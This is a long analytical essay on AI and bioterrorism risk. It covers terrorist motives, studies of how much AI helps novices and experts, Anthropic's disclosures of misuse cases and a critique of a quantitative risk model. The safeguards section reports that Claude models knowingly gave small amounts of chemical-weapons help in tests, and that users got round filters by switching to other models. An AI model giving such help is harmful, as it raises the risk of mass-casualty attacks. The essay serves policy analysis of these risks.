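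### Why most violent people don't want it

Most terrorists want something from living people, such as territory, a change of policy or new recruits. If a separatist group killed a million people, it would be politically impossible for any government to negotiate with it. In 1975 the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins wrote that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. The September 11 attacks showed that some groups want both, but his observation still describes most groups.

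Most people who want mass death have aims that don't depend on bargaining. Some, like Asahara, expect the world to end and want to hasten it. Others want revenge on a whole population, or believe that the survivors could build a purer society. In 1972 police in Chicago charged two students with planning to immunise themselves and a few friends, spread several diseases, and then repopulate the earth. Some of the people they tried to recruit had gone to the authorities.

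That plot was never close to working, but it ended in a fairly typical way, because recruiting people for mass murder is risky. Someone who wants to kill everyone also has few sympathisers to hide with.

### Punishment without a territory to threaten

Most terrorist groups have no capital city, army or population that a victim could threaten in return, and an attacker who intends to die has little reason to fear prison. Holding territory doesn't necessarily make a group easier to deter. By the time the Islamic State used mustard gas, an international coalition was already bombing it and intended to destroy it, so using gas added little to the punishment it could expect.

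Asahara feared the police, and he got rid of Aum's sarin when a newspaper connected the cult with it. When he later expected a raid that might finish the cult, he ordered the subway attack to disrupt it. The threat of police action deterred him while he still had something to save, as a threat may have deterred Saddam Hussein in 1991, but it gave him a reason to attack once he thought he was about to lose everything.

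Governments can also threaten a group's hosts. The Taliban lost power in 2001 because they had sheltered al-Qaeda, which should make other governments more careful about what the groups they shelter are doing. Such threats don't work where nobody controls the territory or against one person working alone.

In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". The nuclear claim was almost certainly a bluff, and it did not stop the invasion of Afghanistan.

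Arrests, raids and air strikes have probably prevented more attacks than fear of punishment has. They reduce the number of capable groups and the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they don't make anyone less willing to try. If they are the main reason the past two decades have been quiet, the danger could return when the pressure eases. Harmouch thinks this is already happening, since al-Qaeda has new safe havens and American intelligence agencies see less of what happens there. The evidence that the group still wants such weapons comes largely from its own publications, including a promise in June 2025 of an attack bigger than September 11. Terrorist groups can easily make such promises, and al-Qaeda has made them before.

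### Supporters who might be repelled

Groups that depend on recruits, donations and places to hide have to consider what their supporters will tolerate. In a 2005 letter, al-Zawahiri warned Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, that filmed beheadings were losing them the sympathy of ordinary Muslims. A group with this worry might well hesitate to spread a disease.

The restraint is weaker when a group can find someone to approve what it wants to do. In May 2003 a Saudi cleric, Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling that permitted using weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. The ruling suggests that some of al-Qaeda's sympathisers had doubts, and that these were not very hard to answer. Al-Zarqawi doesn't seem to have had any doubts. When the Jordanian authorities accused him in 2004 of planning a huge chemical attack in Amman, he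 denied that the bomb was chemical but said he would gladly use such a weapon on Israeli cities if he had one.

The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, are a better example of a group that tried gas and stopped. In 1990 they released chlorine at an army camp, and some of it drifted back over their own fighters. They fought for another 19 years without making gas a regular weapon. They claimed to protect the Tamil population and lived partly on money from Tamils abroad, so they could have lost supporters by using gas again. They also had plenty of explosives and knew that gas could reach their own fighters. We can't tell from this episode which of these reasons mattered most.

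Supporters can't object to an attack they don't know about. Most of Aum's followers didn't know that their leaders were making nerve gas, and the cult denied everything after the subway attack. Most of the Rajneeshees didn't know about the poisonings either. A group can carry out an attack without losing its supporters if it doesn't intend to claim responsibility, and a lone actor may have no supporters to consider.

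### Simpler weapons at hand

Doubts about how useful chemical and biological weapons are to armies apply at least as much to terrorists, because guns, bombs and vehicles are much easier to use and have usually killed more people.

| Attack | Weapon | Attackers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | Timothy McVeigh and an accomplice | 168 |
| Orlando nightclub, 2016 | Guns | One man | 49 |
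| New Orleans, 2025 | Truck driven into a crowd | One man | 14 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Sarin | A cult with hundreds of millions of dollars | 14 |
| Letters in the United States, 2001 | Anthrax | One expert, according to the FBI | 5 |
| Restaurants in Oregon, 1984 | Salmonella | Members of the Rajneesh commune | 0 |

The conventional attacks in the table are among the deadliest of their kind, and most shootings kill far fewer people. Bergen's comparison of Orlando with the anthrax letters is still fair, because the Orlando gunman, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as the sender of the letters, who was one of the country's leading anthrax researchers.

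Attempts to use ricin, a poison from castor beans, have been even less successful. Bergen lists plots in Britain in 2003, Cologne in 2018 and the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025, and none of the plotters got as far as using it. In the British case, officials announced that they had found traces of ricin in a London flat, but later tests found none. By then the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had told the UN Security Council about the supposed network behind the plot, as part of the case for invading Iraq.

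Simpler weapons are a good substitute for chemical and biological ones only for someone who wants to kill dozens or hundreds of people. Nobody can kill a million people with a rifle, so a group like Aum would still have reason to seek chemical or biological weapons. Japan's strict gun laws may also have made chemical weapons more attractive to the cult, which tried to manufacture its own rifles with little success.

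Terrorists may value the fear that a chemical or biological attack causes, even if it kills few people. The anthrax letters closed government buildings for months and affected how President Bush saw the threat of terrorism. A group that mainly wants attention might therefore choose a poor weapon on purpose, which would add to the number of uses without adding many deaths.

### Blowback in apocalyptic groups

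Fear of blowback should be weakest in a group that wants the world to end. Aum's members worked with sarin despite several accidents in which they poisoned themselves. The cult carried on even after the gas nearly killed one of the attackers in a failed assassination.

This shows that Aum accepted danger to individual members, but not necessarily that it would have accepted an uncontrolled epidemic. The agents it released were not contagious. Asahara led followers to Zaire in 1992, reportedly to look for the Ebola virus, but there is no good evidence that they brought any back. He expected his followers to survive the coming war and rule afterwards. A cult with that belief has some reason to fear a disease it can't stop, unless, like the Chicago students, it thinks it can protect itself.

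Jihadist groups have a stronger reason to be careful. Al-Qaeda says it fights on behalf of the world's Muslims, many of whom live in poor countries where a pandemic would kill the most people. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, told a journalist in 2002 that the group had first considered crashing aircraft into nuclear power stations but dropped the idea for the time being, in case things got out of control.

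### Past exaggeration and the shortage of attackers

Bergen argues that the fear of the past 25 years was mostly hype but that AI has changed the situation. American officials' fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped lead them to invade Iraq, and the war then helped create the group that set off the chlorine bombs. Terrorists killed few people with these weapons because the technical barriers were high. Bergen thinks that AI and modern biology are now lowering those barriers, and adds that terrorists are often educated enough to benefit. Of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject.

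Bergen also gives weight to the fact that this time the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. This is only modest evidence, because company leaders know a lot about what their systems can do but have no special knowledge of how many people want to commit mass murder. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. The point about education can also support either side, since engineers have been joining jihadist groups for decades, yet the groups' chemical weapons stayed crude.

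Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios still dominate policy on unconventional weapons, although possible scenarios are not always plausible. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, who gave nine reasons why biological attacks are rare. Olvera was somewhat reassured and concludes that biological weapons are so hard to make that AI may not change much in the near term.

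Another sceptical argument is that few people capable of carrying out an attack want to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet almost none of the recipients attack anyone. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a figure of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and assumes that fewer than one in a million of them would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with such risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that they are busy.

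Biologists have behaved well, which is good evidence that skill doesn't create the wish to kill, but they are not a random sample of humanity. Their long training probably excludes many people with violent obsessions, and those who finish usually have a career to lose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about people who already want to kill but have never had the skill, and the behaviour of biologists doesn't tell us much about them.

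Large truck bombs are a better test because making one has never required an advanced degree. McVeigh killed 168 people in 1995 and showed the public that a former soldier with no scientific training could do it. In the three decades since, no one in the United States has killed nearly that many people with a bomb, although some have tried. Tighter controls on materials, police informers and incompetence explain part of this. But if many people were held back only by the lack of a means of mass murder they could manage alone, there should have been many more attempts.

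## What AI adds, and who has tried to use it

If few people want to commit mass murder, the danger from AI depends partly on how much it helps those few. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much AI raises a person's chance of success compared with other available help, such as a search engine. They have measured it with written tests, planning exercises and laboratory work. So far the gains have been smaller in more realistic tests.

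### Questions and written plans

The simplest way to assess what AI adds is to give a model an exam. By 2023 the leading models scored nearly perfectly on common multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge, according to Transformer. Textbook knowledge isn't enough to make someone good at experiments, so SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, wrote a harder test about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the experts were answering questions in their own specialties.

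These scores measure the model working alone, but a novice may not know what to ask it or when it is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better without a human, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

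In planning exercises, which come closer to a real attack, participants write a plan and experts judge whether it would work. One was the OpenAI study that Walsh used, in which half of the participants had doctorates in biology and half were students. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for those with doctorates and by 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND ran a similar exercise with small teams and public versions of 2023 chatbots, which sometimes refused to answer. It also found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

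Newer models seem to help more. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document Anthropic published with the model in 2026, describes a test in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws. A clear gain for experts is new, but the tasks differed from those of 2024, so the two results can't be compared to measure a trend.

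The scoring is also hard to check, because so few biological attacks have succeeded that the judges have little to compare a plan with.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical work. It reports a randomised trial run for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, whereas earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants.

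Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models of summer 2025 and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used by researchers in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

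Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing the data, but it suggests that the models of that time were unlikely to give novices very large gains.

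AI helped most with growing human cells. At this task, 69 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Small gains on each task don't seem to have added up to a large overall gain. Walsh's calculation multiplied the gains from each step of an attack, and three tasks at 1.4 each would give a gain of about 2.7. But the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.3 for finishing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.4. With so few successes, this may be chance, but AI could also have helped least at the hardest stages, where most people failed.

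The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
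|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, though, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

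GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate the real effect. The trial may understate what a real attacker could do because participants earned an hourly wage, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined person could keep going for years. It may overstate it because participants were given a working laboratory and all the materials, and could do the tasks separately instead of as one project.

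The biggest reason for caution about the trial's results is that the models it used are now well over a year old. The results came out six months after the trial ended. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends a new trial every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run one.

### Whether laboratory skill can be put into words

People who doubt that AI will help attackers much often point to tacit knowledge as a barrier. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is weaker than most safety assessments assume. They think people can put into words most of what makes a technical project succeed, so AI models can teach it. They conversed with three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

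Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who made a powerful explosive through complicated chemistry. He bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, killing eight people, and then killed 69 more in an attack with guns. He had no scientific training and no AI, so the case shows that one determined person can learn difficult practical work alone. But Brent and McKelvey chose it because he succeeded, and we can't tell from it how many others gave up or failed.

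The trial gives some support to each side. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Tacit knowledge was a much weaker barrier for this task than experts had thought, although videos may have conveyed it better than written instructions would have.

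However, about 95 per cent of the people with AI failed to complete the core tasks, using newer models than Brent and McKelvey had tested. A model that gives an expert accurate answers may still not enable a beginner to complete the work.

Some of these failures had little to do with tacit knowledge. In one of the tasks that few people completed, the models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use. AI is supposed to be good at this sort of written information, and better models will probably correct such mistakes before they can make up for a lack of manual skill. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how long the barrier will last.

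Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told the publication Transformer that some "tacit" knowledge may be a large number of separate facts that people can't keep in mind without years of experience. A model can hold all of these facts, which would explain o3's high score on laboratory problems. It would also mean that AI can remove this part of the barrier, but not the rest.

No trial has yet tested whether AI helps people organise a weapons programme. Participants did not have to recruit helpers, buy equipment, keep a secret or decide whom to trust, and such failures may have hurt Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme as much as its lack of knowledge did. AI might be quite good at managing a project, but this is still a guess. Whether it can do so matters at least as much as whether it can improve laboratory skill.

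### Helping experts find something new

Discovery would help trained scientists first, and the evidence about them is thinner.

AI can now propose new biological molecules that work in laboratory tests. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. People usually design proteins with specialised biology software. Laboratory tests found signs that proteins based on the designs attached to all five chosen targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, says about 11 per cent of the designs worked.

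With a success rate of 11 per cent, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, if the results are independent. These results go further than the toxic-molecule experiment of 2022, in which nobody made or tested any of the candidates.

These proteins are still far from being weapons. Attaching to a target is an early step in designing a medicine and doesn't make a protein harmful. Specialised models also supplied some of the sequences and helped choose candidates, and skilled people did the laboratory work.

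The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also found that models do better on parts of the work than on the whole. They had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small loop of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

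GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can increasingly run specialised design software on their own. This could give more people access to the software, but it also lets experts try far more designs. Most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer were more worried about people with some training than about novices. Even with much less help, a virologist who wants to do harm is closer to a weapon than a beginner. METR's colleagues at Active Site tested only beginners, and GovAI says researchers will need new kinds of studies to measure how AI helps experts.

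### Who has asked for help

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Subject of the research | What the user wanted | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
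| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | A grant application for work that could make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Filters blocked the requests, but the research went on and Claude later helped to edit papers about it |
| Bird flu | Help with planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals | Several weeks of mostly clerical help from Anthropic's weakest models |
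| Poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application for work on how the viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones, mainly for medicines | Filters let most of the work through |
| Other toxins and viral proteins | Computer redesign for a national research programme | Filters let most of the work through |

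None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers. The scientists hid which countries they were in, but that is little evidence of bad intent. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in those countries, so a scientist with peaceful aims would have had to do the same.

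The chikungunya work was due to take place at a military research institute, and the user in the last case told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. These details are harder to dismiss, but ordinary military medicine or a secretive bureaucracy could still explain them. Asking the scientists what the work was for might not settle the question, because, as Anthropic points out, most of the staff of the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

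Some press coverage went beyond this evidence. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents the purpose of the research as known, though the article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation." Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, was fair in describing research that could have led to biological weapons.

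We can't infer from the five cases how often people try, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones. It also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Everyone in the five cases already had scientific training, and some had access to laboratories. The cases are evidence that capable people want AI's help, but we can't tell from them whether AI is making anyone newly capable. A beginner who openly asked for help with a weapon would probably have been refused, and the case left out as unremarkable.

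Anthropic found much clearer intent among people working on conventional weapons. The same report describes six such cases in China, Russia and Yemen, in which users wanted rockets, drones and targeting systems. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. These users' choice of conventional weapons fits the older pattern in which violent people prefer weapons they understand, though the stricter filters on biology may also have turned some of them away.

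Individual attackers have used chatbots in much the same way. Las Vegas police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to federal court papers, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Neither attack killed anyone except the attacker. We don't know whether these men learned anything from the chatbots they could not have found with a search engine.

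Security services may know of cases that companies and courts have not made public. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, discussed AI in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. He warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, 2026, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*). He also said that terrorists were seeking to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, including with drones (Adler, 2026, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*). Khanna (2026) reports that MI5's concern has led to a new AI Threat Assessment Centre (*AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

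McCallum said terrorists were already interested in AI, but described the change in biological weapons only as a possibility. The difference matters because an intelligence chief who knew of a biological plot might have to keep it secret but would have little reason to make the danger sound more remote. The speech is modest evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many people are trying.

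### What safeguards can stop

AI companies try to prevent misuse in several ways. Anthropic says it blocks dangerous requests with filters, checks past conversations, limits who can use a model, and secures its models against theft. It first turned on its stronger protections against weapons development with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution. The company says it can no longer rule out that its current models would meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research.

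The evidence on how well these measures work is mixed. The filters pushed the bird flu researcher onto weaker models, but about 90 per cent of the participants in Zhang's study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic also banned the service behind the chikungunya requests, but its operator returned within days and sent sensitive questions to other companies' models.

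The toxin cases show a limit that better filters may not remove. Anthropic designed its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and research on new toxins looks almost the same whether the goal is a painkiller or a poison. The company concludes that it should offer its strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. These checks are a sensible defense against outsiders, but they would have done less to stop Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, because he would probably have passed them.

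### Three effects on the chance of use

AI could increase the number of capable people, encourage more of them to try, and give companies a new way to stop some of them. The laboratory trial, which is mostly evidence about capability, suggests that 2025 models help novices modestly, and the planning exercises suggest that the gain for experts is growing. An analyst can count these gains as more capable people or as a higher success rate among those who try, but counting them as both would exaggerate the risk.

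The trial also provides some evidence about willingness to try, although it wasn't designed to. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced. Access to AI also led more people to start the tasks, but it didn't increase the number who finished. If would-be attackers react the same way, AI could increase the number of attempts before it much increases the number of successes. Some of those attempts would expose the people behind them, and others might cause accidents.

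Warnings can also draw attention to a weapon. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Forecasters expect the risk of a catastrophe to grow more slowly than novices' skill. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. When told to imagine a new trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent, they increased their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Part of the reason they expect risk to grow more slowly must be that laboratory accidents and state programmes don't depend on novices.

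The value of safeguards depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that AI would triple an attacker's chance of success and that companies refuse 80 per cent of the attackers who ask. The refused attackers still have the internet, so their chance is the same as it was before AI. The average chance is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times what it was before AI. If companies also report the people they refuse, and the police stop half of them, the average becomes 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, the same as before AI.

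In this example, detection cancels the remaining help from AI, but only if every attacker uses a model that a company is monitoring. If half of the attackers run an equally good model on their own computers, the average chance of success is twice what it was before AI.

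## Turning the evidence into a probability

To estimate how often AI-assisted attacks would happen, an analyst has to combine how much AI helps with how many people would use that help. Righetti did this in a 2025 model for GovAI. The model covers only the danger that a lone actor builds a contagious virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out governments, larger groups, chemical weapons and anthrax, so it estimates only part of the total risk.

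The model multiplies six numbers:

**A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year**

A is the number of people with enough money to equip a laboratory. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in such a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also manage everything outside it, such as avoiding the police. A × L × O is therefore the number of capable people. R is the attempt rate, E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

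### The chance without further help from AI

Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The last row is the product of those four numbers.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
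| Could make a virus in a laboratory (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could manage the rest (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Expected releases per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The total is 0.0081 releases a year, or about one every 120 years. Righetti gives each release a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.16 per cent. The report's simulation draws each input from a range instead of using a single value. It gives a median annual chance of 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

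The report's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but its text describes the same figures as the share who succeed. Only the text's reading gives totals close to the published ones. The value for people without doctorates is also inconsistent. It is 26 per cent in the detailed tables, 33 per cent in the summary and about 50 per cent in the discussion. At 50 per cent, the chance of an epidemic would be 0.20 per cent.

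The 20 per cent chance of an epidemic is the product of three guesses. Righetti puts the chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic at 40 per cent, the chance that the attacker picks such a design at 50 per cent, and the chance that it then spreads at 80 per cent. Multiplying them gives 16 per cent, which the report rounds up to 20. When forecasters estimated whether a suitable design exists, their answers fell into two clusters, so few of them would hold a view close to the average.

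If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, a probability of 0.16 per cent a year gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year. The published figure is lower, at 2,000, because it is the median of the simulation, while 2.5 million is a mean raised by a few enormous epidemics.

The same distinction affects the headline probability. If the simulated results are skewed as their range suggests, their average is roughly 0.35 per cent, more than twice the median. Someone who needs a single number for the chance of an epidemic next year should use the average, because it gives proper weight to the possibility that attempts are much more common than the best guess.

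### The chance if AI coaches beginners

In the main AI scenario, a model has passed two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti calculates the risk without safeguards. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no gain this large, though newer models may do better.

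| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make a virus in a laboratory (L) | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Expected releases per year | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

The total rises to 0.057 releases a year, or one every 18 years, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises to 1.1 per cent. The simulation gives 1.05 per cent for the annual chance, with a range from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent. Over a decade, the chance of at least one epidemic rises from about 1.5 per cent to 10 per cent.

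AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of expected releases without AI, but only a fifth with it.

O stays the same in this scenario because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI helps people plan, but the people who now succeed in the laboratory are less exceptional than before and so more likely to make mistakes elsewhere.

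In a second scenario, AI also helps to find a virus that experts think could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. This raises the published chance of an epidemic only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent a year, but it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. In this model, wider access makes an epidemic more likely, while discovery mostly makes it deadlier. The result depends on the assumption that nobody who had rejected the existing viruses would try to use the new one, since the attempt rate is the same in both scenarios.

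### How many people would try

The attempt rate is the number with the weakest evidence. An attempt here means at least a month of serious work towards causing an epidemic. Nobody has a direct count of attempts, so Righetti compares them with other rare events.

| Comparison | Basis | Per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Known attempts to get biological agents other than toxins | 13 cases in about 30 years, roughly half by graduates | 0.01 |
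| Past plotters who might have chosen a contagious agent | About 2.5 cases since 1970 | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate the US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Public mass shootings in the United States | 158 from 1976 to 2018 | 0.015 |
| People with beliefs that might justify an epidemic | Size of extremist groups times their rate of violence | 0.0005 |

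The report's main text uses this evidence to estimate a range of about 0.01 to 0.1, but the upper end seems to rest on a mistake. The appendix divides the 32 assassination plots by nearly 80 years and an average of 175 million American adults, which gives about one plot per 400 million people per year. The main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million. The appendix is right, so this comparison supports a rate of 0.0025.

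The model's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million people per year, is about twice the American rate of public mass shootings. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably at least ten times rarer than such shootings. The model's rate therefore looks high, although it isn't strictly comparable with the shooting rate, because one covers attempts and the other completed attacks. The appendix averages several methods to get one attempt per billion people per year, or 0.001 per million, 30 times lower than the model's rate for graduates.

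As another check, applying the rates to everyone in the three groups, including the people who would fail, gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or roughly 80 in 30 years. The database used for the first comparison lists 13 attempts. The model's rates can be right only if most attempts left no public trace, or if capable people are much more willing than others to make an attempt.

Many attempts may have gone unrecorded. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people in the country intend to use it each year. If attempts to cause an epidemic were equally under-reported, the true number could exceed even what the model implies. But ricin is much easier to make than a virus, so it probably attracts more people who are not very serious.

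The model's rate of attempts for biologists is ten times its rate for other graduates. Righetti argues that specialists are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, which could make them more likely to try. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, is an example. Some of the experts and forecasters who reviewed the report thought specialists would be less likely to try, because people with technical degrees tend to have more to lose. The model's rate implies one attempt by a biologist somewhere in the world every 22 years, which is too few to settle the question from the historical record.

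### How long they would keep trying

Someone who works at a difficult task for a year is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after two months. Righetti therefore estimates that, of the would-be attackers who put in at least one month, 32 per cent would last three months, 16 per cent six months, 8 per cent a year and 4 per cent two years. In these estimates, the share still working after t months is about 1/t.

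The evidence is indirect. Case studies of bombings and other plots suggest that between 5 and 45 per cent of attackers would prepare for at least a year. For biological weapons specifically, forecasters put the figure at about 5 per cent. The report also looks at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, as a rough check on human persistence in general.

Persistence explains much of the 1 per cent laboratory success rate for science graduates. The median forecaster gave a graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. About 16 per cent of would-be attackers would stop between three and six months, 8 per cent would stop between six months and a year, and 8 per cent would carry on for longer:

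**0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%**

More than half of the successes come from the 8 per cent who last at least a year. Even if AI helped so much that the 32 per cent who last at least three months all had the 7 per cent chance of success that now takes a year, the overall success rate would be only about 2.2 per cent (0.32 × 7%).

This casts some doubt on the 11 per cent in the AI scenario. That figure comes from an imagined trial in which volunteers are paid to succeed and most would presumably stay for the full three months. If only 32 per cent of real attackers stayed that long, and 11 per cent of those succeeded, the overall rate would be about 3.5 per cent. Using that rate for science graduates would lower the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario from 1.1 to about 0.7 per cent a year. But people who continued longer would do better, and AI might encourage attackers to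 persist by giving them early signs of progress.

### Changing the attempt rate

The following table repeats the calculation with different attempt rates and leaves everything else as it was.

| Attempt rates | Without AI's help, per year | AI scenario, per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7 times |
| All ten times lower | 0.016% | 0.11% | 7 times |
| All ten times higher | 1.6% | 11% | 7 times |
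| AI does not make anyone more willing | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4 times |
| One per billion for people without doctorates | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2.3 times |
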